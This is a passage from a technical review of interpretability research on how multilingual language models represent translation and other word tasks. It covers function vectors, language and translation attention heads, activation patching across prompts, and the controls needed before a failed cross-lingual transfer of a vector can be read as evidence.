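Laiyk and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring heads for French, German and Spanish to explain why a vector from one language pair affects so many others. All three lists shared 8 heads in Gemma, 7 in Llama and 6 in Tiny Aya. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads, so three random sets of ten would share any head only about 2% of the time.

The overlap shows that the model uses many of the same components, but the same head can have a different output for each language. Todd and colleagues' function vectors for antonyms and translation use all the same heads by design and still lead to different answers. Directly comparing the heads' average outputs for French, German and Spanish prompts would be more informative.

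The scrambled prompts may also have favoured heads that do not depend on the output language. The researchers shuffled the French words among the examples, which destroys the match in meaning but leaves every answer in French. A head that only signals "French" adds little to such a prompt and scores low, while heads that signal "same meaning" score high. A function vector built this way should therefore depend less on the output language than the model's full representation of the task does.

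Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, took prompts such as 'English: "cloud" - 中文:' and replaced the name of the output language, here 中文 ("Chinese"), with "Nothing". In Llama 2 7B, the important attention heads overlapped by more than 60% between translation directions that shared an input or output language, and by more than 70% between a direction and its reverse, such as Chinese to English and English to Chinese. Every direction compared included Chinese.

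Removing the name of the output language should mainly reveal heads that respond to it. A later comparison in *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The paper sorted heads into those for the output language and those for equivalence of meaning, and four of Zhang's top five heads for English to Chinese were language heads. Overlap between directions thus appears in both kinds of heads, but Zhang's figures do not directly confirm those of Laiyk and colleagues, whose method favours heads for meaning.

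### Removing the vector

Adding a vector may have effects that the model never produces on its own. Laiyk and colleagues therefore also did the opposite and removed the vector's direction from the hidden state by projection:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v_t)\,\hat v_t$$

The product $h \cdot \hat v_t$ measures how far the hidden state extends in the direction of the vector, and the formula subtracts that amount. For a example with two dimensions instead of thousands, suppose $h = (1.0, 0.5)$ and $\hat v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$. The product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, so the new state is (0.4, −0.3). Its product with $\hat v_t$ is 0.24 − 0.24 = 0, so nothing is left in that direction, and everything at right angles to it is unchanged.

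Removing the direction made the correct translations rank lower. This happened with all three vectors and also affected other output languages, so the models seem to use the direction when they process these prompts, even for languages other than the one it came from.

The researchers tested whether the damage was specific to translation by running the edited models on eight English benchmarks of reasoning, reading and general knowledge, and on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, in German, Spanish and French. They report that accuracy changed by at most 1–2 points, but their table shows a 3-point drop for Gemma on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

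These small losses rule out general damage, but they provide little evidence for or against the "name this concept" interpretation. The benchmarks are mostly multiple choice, and a model can choose an answer without finding a word for a concept. A more direct test would be to ask the edited models for English synonyms, or for the word that fits a definition. If they also failed at those tasks, the direction would not be specific to translation.

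### Instruction-tuned models and whole sentences

An earlier version of the paper included two more tests that the latest version omits. In one, Laiyk and colleagues took vectors from the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Tiny Aya and added them to the instruction-tuned versions. Correct translations again ranked higher in several output languages, so the direction keeps at least some of its function through instruction tuning. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on translation data hardly changed which attention heads mattered for English-to-Chinese translation, whereas further pretraining on a billion tokens of web text changed them considerably.

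The other test used 150 whole sentences. The researchers generated text from the model with the vector, detected the language of the output, and compared the output with the reference translation in that language. They scored it with XCOMET, a neural network's estimate of translation quality, and BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference. XCOMET scores showed some success, though less consistently than when the researchers instructed the model to translate. BLEU scores were mostly low for every method.

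The model could answer in any language, so this test doesn't measure control over the output language. It does show that the vector can sometimes make the model produce a translation, in addition to improving the translation's rank. The effect was weak, and the latest version of the paper lists transfer to sentences as an open question.

Wu, Liu and colleagues give firmer evidence about generated sentences in *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), using a different intervention. They searched the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B for learned features that were active in most English–Chinese translation prompts and had a consistent effect on the hidden state. They then doubled the strength of one such feature while the model translated from English into four languages. The table shows the results for a feature in layer 12. COMET is a score for translation quality. The hallucination rate is the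 share of outputs that another language model judged unfaithful, including answers in the wrong language and repetitions of the input.

| Output language | COMET | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 73.6 → 78.0 | 19.2% → 10.4% |
| Japanese | 44.8 → 47.6 | 30.8% → 17.9% |
| Russian | 54.4 → 55.6 | 29.5% → 16.4% |
| Arabic | 40.5 → 42.0 | 42.5% → 29.5% |

The feature helped in three languages that were not used to select it. Quality improved less in these languages than in Chinese, but hallucinations fell by 13 points in each, compared with 9 in Chinese. The prompts named the output language, so the feature did not have to supply it. Wu and colleagues found that the feature also made the model more likely to begin its answer with stock phrases that introduce a translation. The feature seems to strengthen the model's tendency to translate. This effect is hard to explain as a signal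 to "name this concept", but the experiment tested a single feature, and a function vector may contain several such signals.

### Changing the input language

Laiyk and colleagues extracted every vector from pairs with English input and applied it to English words. Their results therefore don't show whether the vectors encode "translate" or only "translate out of English", or whether they would work on French or Hindi words. Opiełka and colleagues found that Spanish antonym vectors pushed Llama 3.1 70B towards French, which is also consistent with a signal to output a language other than English.

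Translation directions that do not involve English also share heads. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied all 56 directions between English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew, including 42 without English. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most widely shared heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 directions. Each of these heads almost always had the same kind of effect across directions, either favouring or opposing the correct translation.

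To find these heads, they kept the reference translation fixed and replaced the input sentence with an unrelated one. A head scored high if it made the reference more likely when the matching sentence was in the prompt. This finds heads that carry the content of a sentence to the point where the translation begins. Both prompts contain the same two translation examples, so a head that only signals that the task is translation would not score high.

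Removing the ten heads that most favoured correct translations reduced BLEU in all eight output languages, by about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers. It also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers to exam-style questions within one language, and had a smaller effect on judgements of grammar. Translation therefore uses some of the same heads as tasks that involve no second language. This makes the "name this concept" reading more plausible, because a model that already has a way to carry meaning forward could use it for both translations and synonyms.

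Brinton and colleagues also found little sign that performance depends on particular pairs of languages. They approximated the BLEU score for translating from language $S$ into language $T$ as

$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \mu + \alpha_S + \beta_T$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_S$ depends only on the input language and $\beta_T$ only on the output language. For instance, if the average is 20, French input adds 3 and Hindi output subtracts 6, the prediction for French to Hindi is 17. This sum explained 93% of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B and 88% in Aya 23 8B. A general translation vector would fit such a pattern, but so would separate mechanisms for each pair whose quality happened to depend on how well the model knows the two languages.

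### Changing both languages

Lasnier and colleagues moved vectors from one translation direction to another whose source and target languages were both different. They used whole sentences in Gemma 3 12B and covered 20 directions: from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Wolof, and from each of these into English. Their *equivalence vectors* come from heads that matter when the example translations no longer match the input sentences. Separate vectors supply the output language.

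They put each sentence in a prompt that did not mention translation or any language, and added each kind of vector to 1% of the heads. Then they kept the language vectors fixed and took the equivalence vectors from another translation direction. For example, they used equivalence vectors from French-to-English examples to translate English into Japanese. Output quality stayed about the same for most combinations, but vectors from directions with Wolof, which the model handles poorly, worked less well.

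This is better evidence for a shared translation operation than a change in rank would be, because the scores measure whole sentences the model produced in a chosen language. However, English was always one of the two languages, so the experiment did not test pairs such as French to Japanese.

The equivalence vectors also did poorly without the language vectors, so they are not a complete instruction to translate. They may contain something like "express the same meaning", which is close to a whole-sentence version of "name this concept". A simple test would be to add them to an English sentence together with the language vectors for English. If the model paraphrased the sentence, the vectors would not be specific to translation.

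Lasnier and colleagues also compared the average outputs of the strongest equivalence head. Cosine similarities between translation directions were mostly 0.7 to 0.9, while similarities to the head's average output on random web text were close to 0. But the translation prompts all had a question-and-answer layout that the web text lacked, and function vectors for different operations can be very similar when their prompts look alike. The same head's output for antonym prompts in that layout would be a better baseline.

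Whole hidden states behave differently from these selected heads. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) replaced the hidden state at the last token of one translation prompt with a state from another translation direction. Some pairs of directions shared the output language, some shared the input language, and some shared neither, such as Kashmiri to Chinese and Hindi to English. Besides states from the same sentence, they inserted an average over many sentences, which doesn't hold the content of any one sentence.

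When both directions translated into English, as with Hindi and Kashmiri input, using the average state at layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B barely changed translation quality (−0.3 points on chrF++, which measures overlap with the reference out of 100). The information needed at the last token for translation at that layer apparently depends little on the input language. The evidence is limited because the prompt still contained five examples of its own, from which later layers could recover the task.

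When the prompt asked for another language but the inserted state came from translation into English, the model switched to English. Across six pairs of translation directions, inserting the average state at layer 16 raised similarity to the English reference by 32 points. The average state had no information about the sentence in the prompt, so the model must have translated that sentence and taken the output language from the inserted state. It was much harder to switch the output to other languages, even with a state from the same sentence. At most 44% of outputs switched from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian.

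Qian and Scherrer conclude that the middle layers default to English at first and select a specific other language only later, around layer 24 in this model. They found the same order in Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. This offers another explanation for the English words in the "fridge" list. "Refrigerator" may have gained most because the vector was added in the middle layers, where the model still defaults to English, rather than because the vector means "name this concept". With English operands, both explanations predict the same tokens. Adding a vector from French–Spanish pairs to a French word would distinguish them. An English default would favour the English translation, whereas a naming vector should also promote French synonyms and the French word itself.

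## Moving output language and word meaning separately

If a model represents the output language separately from the rest of a task, an experimenter should be able to change either the language or the word's meaning without changing the other. Dumas and colleagues made both kinds of change in 2024 by patching activations in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

Each of their prompts contained five translated words, followed by a word to translate and an opening quotation mark. For example, one prompt translated "book" from German into Italian, and another translated "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the last token's hidden state from the German–Italian prompt into the French–Chinese one, one layer at a time, and recorded which word the model then favoured.

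| Layer of the patch | Output | Word comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | French–Chinese prompt | French–Chinese prompt |
| 12–16 | limone ("lemon" in Italian) | French–Chinese prompt | German–Italian prompt |
| 17–31 | libro ("book" in Italian) | German–Italian prompt | German–Italian prompt |

The pattern is an average over 200 pairs of prompts. The change from "limone" to "libro" begins at about layer 16 and takes several layers. Between layers 12 and 16, the copied state already determines that the answer will be Italian but does not yet contain "book". The later layers read the French word from its own position and translate it into Italian.

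Dumas and colleagues also examined why the early patches have no effect. They patched in the state from a prompt with the same layout but random words in random languages, so there was no task to infer. Up to layer 11, the model still gave the right Chinese word. In these layers, the last token seems to hold little more than a marker for where the answer goes. Patching in a state from a prompt without examples reduced performance from layer 4, which suggests that this marker depends on the examples.

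Both prompts asked for a translation, so the experiment separates the output language from the word being translated but not from the act of translating. A state from layer 14 might contain only "Italian" or the whole task, "translate into Italian". Patching from an Italian antonym prompt into a French–Chinese translation prompt would distinguish the two. Given the French word "chaud" ("hot"), the model would output "caldo" ("hot") if the state contained only the language and "freddo" ("cold") if it contained the whole task.

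The separation is less clear in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, where patching raised the probability of the same word in Italian by a smaller amount. These models may compute the language and the word in overlapping layers.

### Averaging a word over several languages

None of these patches produced "book" in Chinese, because information about the output language reaches the prompt's last token before information about the word does. To change only the word, Dumas and colleagues patched at the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and all later layers. The model then gave the Chinese for "book" with high probability if the patch began at layer 15 or earlier. By layer 16, most of the information about the original word has already reached the prompt's last token.

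These results fit two hypotheses. Under the *shared-meaning* hypothesis, the model represents a word's meaning independently of its language, and the last layers express it in the language the prompt requires. Under the *language-pair* hypothesis, the model has separate representations for "Buch" and "livre", the German and French words for "book", and converts one into the other. With ten languages, the shared-meaning hypothesis would require ten mechanisms, one for each output language, while the language-pair hypothesis would require 90, one for each translation direction.

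If meanings are shared, the state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ could be a sum $z_C + z_\ell$, and averaging it over $k$ languages gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the model represents meaning and language separately, averaging the states for a word and its translation keeps the shared meaning and mixes the language parts. With invented numbers, if the state for the German "Buch" is (4, 2, 0) and the state for the Russian "книга" is (4, 0, 2), their average is (4, 1, 1), where the first number represents meaning and the other two represent language. If the language-pair hypothesis is right, the states have no such common part, and averaging them should disrupt the model's output.

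Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one word over five prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They inserted the average into the French–Chinese prompt, again for 200 pairs. This made the correct Chinese word more probable than inserting a state from a single German–Italian prompt did. Averaging over five different sets of German–Italian examples did not produce this gain. Averaging over languages gave the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

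The result supports shared meanings, but a model might produce the right word from an average even without them. Five unrelated vectors of equal length each have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 ($1/\sqrt{5}$) with their average, which could be enough for later layers to distinguish one of them. Part of the gain may also have come from including Chinese among the five input languages, because one of the averaged states then came from the correct Chinese word. The German–Italian prompts did not have that advantage.

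A further experiment avoids the problem with Chinese. Dumas and colleagues inserted averaged states into prompts that list words with their definitions, and let the model write the next definition. They used a neural model to score how similar the results were to definitions in BabelNet. When the definitions were in English, none of the averaged states came from prompts with English words, but Llama 2 7B still scored at least about as well as when it saw the English word. Averaging states over several languages led to slightly better scores than using states from one language.

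A word's representations in different languages therefore seem likely to share a large part. That part may not be neutral between languages, since the average would work just as well if it were closest to the English word. The concepts were also things one can draw, such as a book or a lemon, so the results do not directly cover adjectives like "hot", which are more typical of antonym tests.

### Heads for the word and heads for the language

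A hidden state combines the contributions of many components, so patching it does not show which components supply the word and which supply the language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) instead patched selected attention heads.

Feucht and colleagues began by asking how models copy text. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. They searched for heads that copy whole words and named them *concept induction heads*. Despite the similar name, these are not the heads behind Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors, which were found by searching for similar outputs across formats.

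Suppose the tokenizer splits "waxwing", a kind of bird, into "w", "ax" and "wing". The clean prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again, followed by "w". In the corrupted prompt, different random tokens take the place of the whole first half, so there is nothing left to copy. The researchers patch one head's output from the clean prompt into the corrupted one at the position just before "w", and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises one position later. Over a set $W$ of words, with $c_2$ as the second token of word $c$, the score is

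$$\text{score}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{c \in W}\big(P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\big)$$

A head that copied only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". The score comes from 1,024 names and other multi-token expressions.

With this ranking, they returned to the translation prompts of Dumas and colleagues. They patched the outputs of the top heads in Llama 2 7B from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, at the last token and at every token the model then generated. If the Spanish word meant "child", the model produced the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the word's meaning but kept the output language. No patch of whole hidden states at the last token had done this.

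The intervention worked best with about 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. It also worked in Llama 3 8B, and for patches from Russian–Spanish into English–Japanese and from French–English into German–Russian, although the last was the least successful. Feucht and colleagues used a lenient measure of success, counting an output as correct if it contained the expected word or was only a fragment of it.

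Patching the outputs of the heads with the highest function-vector scores from French–English prompts into a German–Russian prompt made Llama 2 7B translate the German–Russian prompt's word into English instead of Russian. Patching the concept induction heads had the reverse effect. However, patching the function-vector heads from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not switch the output to Italian, so the evidence that these heads set the output language is limited to a switch to English.

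English may be a special case. Qian and Scherrer also found it far easier to switch a model to English than to other languages. Replacing the heads' outputs in a German–Russian prompt removes whatever they contributed towards answering in Russian. A model that defaults to English might then answer in English even if the new outputs carry no information about language. If so, patches from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese should sometimes produce English words.

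In both Llama models, the same head ranks first in both sets by a large margin. In Llama 2 7B, this head is in layer 14, and its word-copying score is about ten times that of the next head, though still only 0.0011. The two scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models that Feucht and colleagues studied. Since both patches included the top head, the difference in their effects must come mainly from the other heads.

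Feucht and colleagues tested which tasks depend on these heads by replacing the heads' outputs with averages from unrelated text. Each task had 1,024 prompts, which contained a numbered list of ten words and a second list that the model had to complete with their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. Without the concept induction heads, Llama 2 7B became much worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. Without the heads that copy single tokens, it failed to copy random tokens but did well on the other tasks.

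Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B gave similar results, except that removing OLMo's concept induction heads also made it worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, removing the heads that copy single tokens hurt performance on the semantic tasks too.

Concept induction heads probably carry the meaning of "hot" to the last position, where the model needs it whether the answer is "cold", "warm" or "chaud". This would explain the loss of antonyms even if the heads do not find opposites. Removing the function-vector heads damaged the same three tasks, as expected if the model needs both the word's meaning and the operation to apply to it.

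### Language and meaning in whole sentences

Lasnier and colleagues searched directly for language heads and meaning heads by scrambling the examples in two ways. The invented examples below are for English-to-French translation.

| Prompt | Answer to "The cat is asleep" | Answer to "I bought some bread" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Le chat dort | J'ai acheté du pain |
| Language scrambled | El gato duerme | パンを買いました |
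| Meaning scrambled | Il neige à Lyon | La porte est ouverte |

When the language is scrambled, every answer is a correct translation, but the output language varies between examples. When the meaning is scrambled, every answer is in French, but none translates its sentence. For each kind of prompt, the researchers replaced one head's output with its average from clean prompts and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token rose. They did this at the token of the reference translation where predictions from the clean and scrambled prompts differed most.

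*Language heads* are the heads that help most when the language is scrambled, and *translation heads* are the ones that help most when the meaning is scrambled. In Gemma 3 12B, only five to ten heads stood out, and they were largely the same for all 20 translation directions. One example in the prompt was enough to identify them.

The two groups overlap little. With the top 5% of heads in each group, the Jaccard index (the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one) was 0.13, so each group shares about 23% of its heads with the other. Two random groups of this size would have an index of about 0.03, about a fifth of the observed value. In other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the index was typically below 0.2.

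Adding vectors from 1% of each kind of head to a bare prompt gave Gemma 3 12B an average BLEU score of 34.9 for translation out of English. It scored 37.5 with five examples in the prompt and no added vectors. The second average also includes translation into English, which is usually easier, so the true gap may be smaller.

Adding only one kind of vector suggests what each kind contributes. The paper lists five sentences that the model should have translated into French. With the vectors from translation heads alone, all five outputs had the right meaning, but two were in Chinese and one was in Spanish. With the vectors from language heads alone, all five outputs were in French. Three were good translations, but the other two were only the word "Vrai" ("True"). So the language vectors can cause a translation by themselves, perhaps because a French answer to an English sentence is likely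 to be a translation.

This separation explains why equivalence vectors, which come from translation heads, could be taken from another translation direction with little loss. Across all 400 pairings of the 20 directions, the scores depended mainly on which direction the language vectors came from.

The content of the vectors fits this division. When converted into tokens, the French language vector in Gemma 3 4B gave words such as "Québec" and "France", and the Swahili vector gave words such as "Tanzania" and "Kenya". The equivalence vectors mostly gave a mixture of tokens from several languages with no obvious common meaning.

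The effect of setting heads to zero depended on the translation direction. When Gemma 3 12B was explicitly instructed to translate out of English, removing 1% of the language heads made it mix languages. One French sentence about the astronomer Aristarchus continued with "said that the Solar System moved around the Sun". When the model was instructed to translate into English, it stayed in English without these heads, and removing translation heads did more damage. The model seems to need its language heads mainly to produce languages other than English. This makes it more plausible that the switch from Russian to English in Feucht's experiment came from removing a signal for Russian.

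### The opposite order in factual recall

In translation, Llama 2 7B determines the output language before the word. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the opposite order when models complete factual statements. In two multilingual models, XGLM 7.5B and EuroLLM 9B, they copied the last token's hidden state from an English prompt into a prompt in another language.

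One experiment used English and Spanish prompts with the same subject but different relations, such as "France's capital is" and "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). Patching from the English prompt into the Spanish one in the middle layers often produced "París", which answers the English prompt in Spanish. The copied state therefore contained the relation "capital" but did not yet determine the output language.

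Another experiment kept the relation and changed the subject, using a Spanish prompt about the capital of Germany. Patching at somewhat later layers often produced the English "Berlin". At those layers, the patched state also determined the language, but the model still took the subject from the Spanish prompt.

The table gives the share of examples in which EuroLLM produced each kind of answer. The headings use the Spanish case as an illustration.

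| Language of the application prompt | "París": new relation, language unchanged | "French": relation unchanged, answer in English | "Berlin": subject unchanged, answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.7% | 2.8% | 34.2% |
| Turkish | 56.9% | 4.5% | 25.4% |
| Russian | 61.7% | 9.3% | 63.5% |
| Ukrainian | 66.0% | 2.3% | 62.5% |
| Korean | 71.4% | 5.1% | 75.7% |
| Arabic | 52.8% | 0.8% | 65.7% |
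| Vietnamese | 3.9% | 8.0% | 16.1% |

The relation often moved without the language, but the reverse was rare. Vietnamese is the exception, and the only one of these languages that EuroLLM's training did not cover. All the examples are facts that the model already completed correctly, so the percentages do not describe its performance on facts in general.

Fierro and colleagues found no such stages in mT5, which has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. The relation and the language reached the last token in roughly the same layers, and the relation moved without the language in at most 6.3% of examples. Every layer of the decoder has access to the encoder's finished representation of the input, so the decoder may not need to collect the two at different times.

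The results for translation and for facts conflict less than they seem to, because both fit the sequence of operation, output language and then answer. The meaning of the operand arrives last in the translation experiment, and the relation, which corresponds to the operation, arrives first in the factual experiment. Dumas and colleagues always used translation prompts, so they could not observe when the operation arrived.

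If this sequence also holds for antonyms, there should be a range of layers where the last token's state contains "opposite" but not yet the output language. A vector extracted there would be a good candidate for transfer between languages. But the order may depend on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues changed the output language by editing features at the final quotation mark in the first few layers, before the layers where they edited the operation.

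Two other works on factual recall also place the change of language late. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) reports that models keep facts in a language-independent form through most layers and move to specific languages only in the final ones. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models recall facts through a mechanism centred on English and then translate the English answer. In this account the answer comes before the output language, whereas Fierro and colleagues find that the last token encodes the language just before the model retrieves the answer. Both could be right if the model first records which language it needs and later puts the answer into that language.

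Fierro's experiments are also limited because all the copied states came from English prompts. An answer of "Berlin" could mean that the state contained "English", or that it lacked "Spanish" and the model fell back on English. Copying a Korean state into a Spanish prompt would help separate these explanations. The Italian result of Dumas and colleagues does not have this limitation.

### What function-vector heads carry

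Laiyk and colleagues' translation vectors, which come from function-vector heads, raised the rank of correct translations in ten languages. This is hard to reconcile with Feucht and colleagues' finding that function-vector heads can set the output language, because a component that selects one language should not promote translations in ten.

The way the researchers intervened could explain part of the difference. Feucht and colleagues replaced head outputs in a few-shot prompt, which can remove the signal for Russian and make the model default to English. Laiyk and colleagues added a vector to a bare word, which removes nothing and may not determine the output language.

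But adding an averaged vector to a bare prompt does not by itself leave the output language undetermined. Lasnier and colleagues did the same with whole sentences, and their language vectors reliably selected the output language. Averaging preserves the language as long as all the extraction prompts share it. The choice of heads seems to matter more. When they added vectors from translation heads alone, the model translated into French, Chinese or Spanish, much as expected from a vector that favours many languages.

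Laiyk and colleagues selected heads using shuffled examples, which correspond to Lasnier's meaning-scrambled prompts, so they should have found mostly translation heads. Feucht and colleagues ranked function-vector heads with the same kind of score, so their ranking should similarly favor translation heads. This is another reason to suspect that the switch to English in their experiment came mainly from what the patch removed.

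The choice of measure adds to the apparent conflict, since Laiyk and colleagues measured rank, while Feucht and colleagues looked at the words the model produced. A vector with a strong signal for translation and a weak one for French could pass both tests. Opiełka and colleagues' results with French and Spanish function vectors are consistent with a weak, imprecise language signal.

A direct test would take the outputs of one set of function-vector heads from English–Italian prompts and apply them, both by replacement and by addition, in a few-shot German–Russian prompt and in a bare prompt. The experimenter would record the total probability of correct answers in Italian, English, Russian and several other languages. As a control, the same heads could receive their average outputs from unrelated text. If the control also turned Russian answers into English ones, the switch would not be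 evidence that the heads carry a signal for English. If only the outputs from English–Italian prompts led to Italian answers, the heads would carry a signal for a specific output language.

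## What a failed transfer can and cannot show

Suppose a researcher extracts a vector from English antonym pairs, adds it to French prompts and gets almost no French opposites. The obvious conclusion is that the model has separate antonym operations for English and French. But this only follows if several other things are true:

1. The vector contains the model's representation of the antonym operation.
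2. It contains nothing else that gets in the way, such as a preference for English or for the layout of the extraction prompts.
3. The model can find French opposites.
4. The researcher added the vector at a layer, position and strength at which the model can use it.
5. The scoring recognizes a correct answer.

With $S$ for "the operation is shared between the languages", $A_1$ to $A_5$ for these assumptions and $T$ for "the transfer succeeds", the argument starts from

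$$S \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_5 \;\Rightarrow\; T.$$

If $T$ is false, at least one claim on the left is false, but it need not be $S$. Each rival explanation has a control that could detect it.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The vector never captured the operation | Apply it in its own language |
| It also contains the extraction language | Count correct answers in both languages |
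| It also contains the prompt format | Change the format and keep the language |
| The model can't do the task in the application language | Give it solved examples in that language, without a vector |
| The layer, position or strength is wrong | Apply a vector from the application language at the same settings, then search over settings |
| The scoring rejects valid answers | Accept every valid word, and read a sample of the outputs |

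Without a count in both languages, the French opposites that Opiełka and colleagues obtained for "salty" would look like failures.

### How often vectors fail within one language

A failed transfer is weaker evidence against a shared operation if vectors often fail even without a change of language. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested how often they fail on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation between English and each of French, Spanish, German and Italian, in both directions. They always applied a vector to the task and languages it came from, so a change of language could not cause a failure.

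The table gives the share of model–task combinations in which zero-shot prompts with a vector recovered more than a given fraction of the accuracy the model reached with five examples.

| Method | 50% recovered | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Whole hidden state, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

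Da Silva and colleagues tried eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer to find the best settings. They report the highest score from any setting on 50 test words, which favours the vectors. Even so, function vectors recovered 90% of the five-example accuracy in only about half of the combinations.

A rough calculation shows what this means for transfer between languages. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that an operation is shared or language-specific, and that transfer always fails if it is language-specific. If transfer of a shared operation still fails with probability $q$, then after a failure the probability that the operation is language-specific is

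$$P(\text{language-specific} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5q} = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

Taking $q$ from the 90% column gives a probability of 56% for the default settings ($q = 0.80$), so the failure barely changes the odds. The best settings ($q = 0.48$) give 68%. If the researcher had first confirmed that the vector and settings work within each language, and this reduced $q$ to 0.1, the same failure would raise the probability to 91%. The starting odds and the 0.1 are invented, but the calculation shows why researchers should run same-language controls first.

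### Layer, position and strength

Some of the failures came from building the vector with too few heads. For capital cities in Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector had little effect until Da Silva and colleagues included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's total. Translation out of English also generally needed more heads than translation into English. A researcher who used ten heads for both directions could mistake the resulting difference in performance for a fact about the languages.

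The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks. Davidson and colleagues added all their vectors about a third of the way through the model. Vectors from instructions worked poorly at that depth in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, apparently because the layer did not suit that model. Accuracy rose when they chose the best layer for each model, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

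The position of the token can matter even more. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* tests this in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters by taking hidden states from different tokens in prompts with alternating "Q:" and "A:" lines and inserting them at the matching tokens of zero-shot prompts. States from the colon just before the answer restored the task in most cases, while those from "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A" restored almost nothing for most tasks.

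Yet a simple linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from any of these tokens, with almost perfect accuracy. So a hidden state can contain information about a task without making the model perform that task in another prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* also reports that the vectors for two counting tasks recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, even when they came from prompts with 32 examples.

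Researchers are particularly at risk of using the wrong token position when they translate prompts. French typography puts a space before a colon, and Chinese text often uses a different colon character. If the tokenizer divides the end of the prompt differently, the last token may no longer be the one at which the model prepares its answer. Using the same English labels in every language would avoid this, but would also add English to the French and Chinese prompts.

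Intervention strength is harder to standardize. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied past tenses in a Qwen model and English–Spanish translation in a Llama model. They took the last token's hidden state from a prompt with correct examples and inserted it into the same prompt with scrambled examples. Inserting it at one layer had less than 2% of the effect of inserting the matching states at that layer and all later ones.

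The function vectors produced 54% of the full effect at that layer in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But they were much larger than the typical difference between the two prompts' hidden states, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama, and they had almost no effect when scaled down to the size of that difference.

Both prompts contained the same task and languages, so a single-layer patch can fail even when the inserted state comes from a prompt that demonstrates the task correctly. Shih and colleagues chose the layer because the function vector worked well there, but the patch might have worked better at a later layer. One failed patch is therefore not reliable evidence that two prompts use different operations.

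### Format, ability and scoring

A researcher can test whether format could explain a failure by changing the format within one language. Nadaf (*Steerable but Not Decodable*, 2026) did this for 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight English wordings, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf extracted a vector from each wording and applied it to the other seven.

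In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, moving a task vector to another wording of the prompt reduced accuracy by less than 10 points for antonyms, plurals and past tenses. English–Spanish translation lost the most, 17.6 points, mainly because a few wordings produced weak vectors in the first place. However, every wording contained a word that hinted at the task, so the prompts that received the vector already supplied part of what it was supposed to contribute.

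Changing the answer format seems to matter more than changing the wording, judging by the weak effect of Opiełka and colleagues' multiple-choice vectors on open-ended prompts. If a researcher compares English multiple-choice prompts with French open-ended ones, a failure could come from the change in language or the change in format.

Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing the attention heads that mattered for instructions but averaging those heads' outputs over prompts with examples, or the reverse. Both kinds worked less well than vectors whose heads and outputs came from the same kind of prompt. Selecting heads on English prompts and recording their outputs on French ones could weaken the French vector in the same way. Davidson and colleagues also point out that failing to find a common task representation with their method does not prove that none exists.

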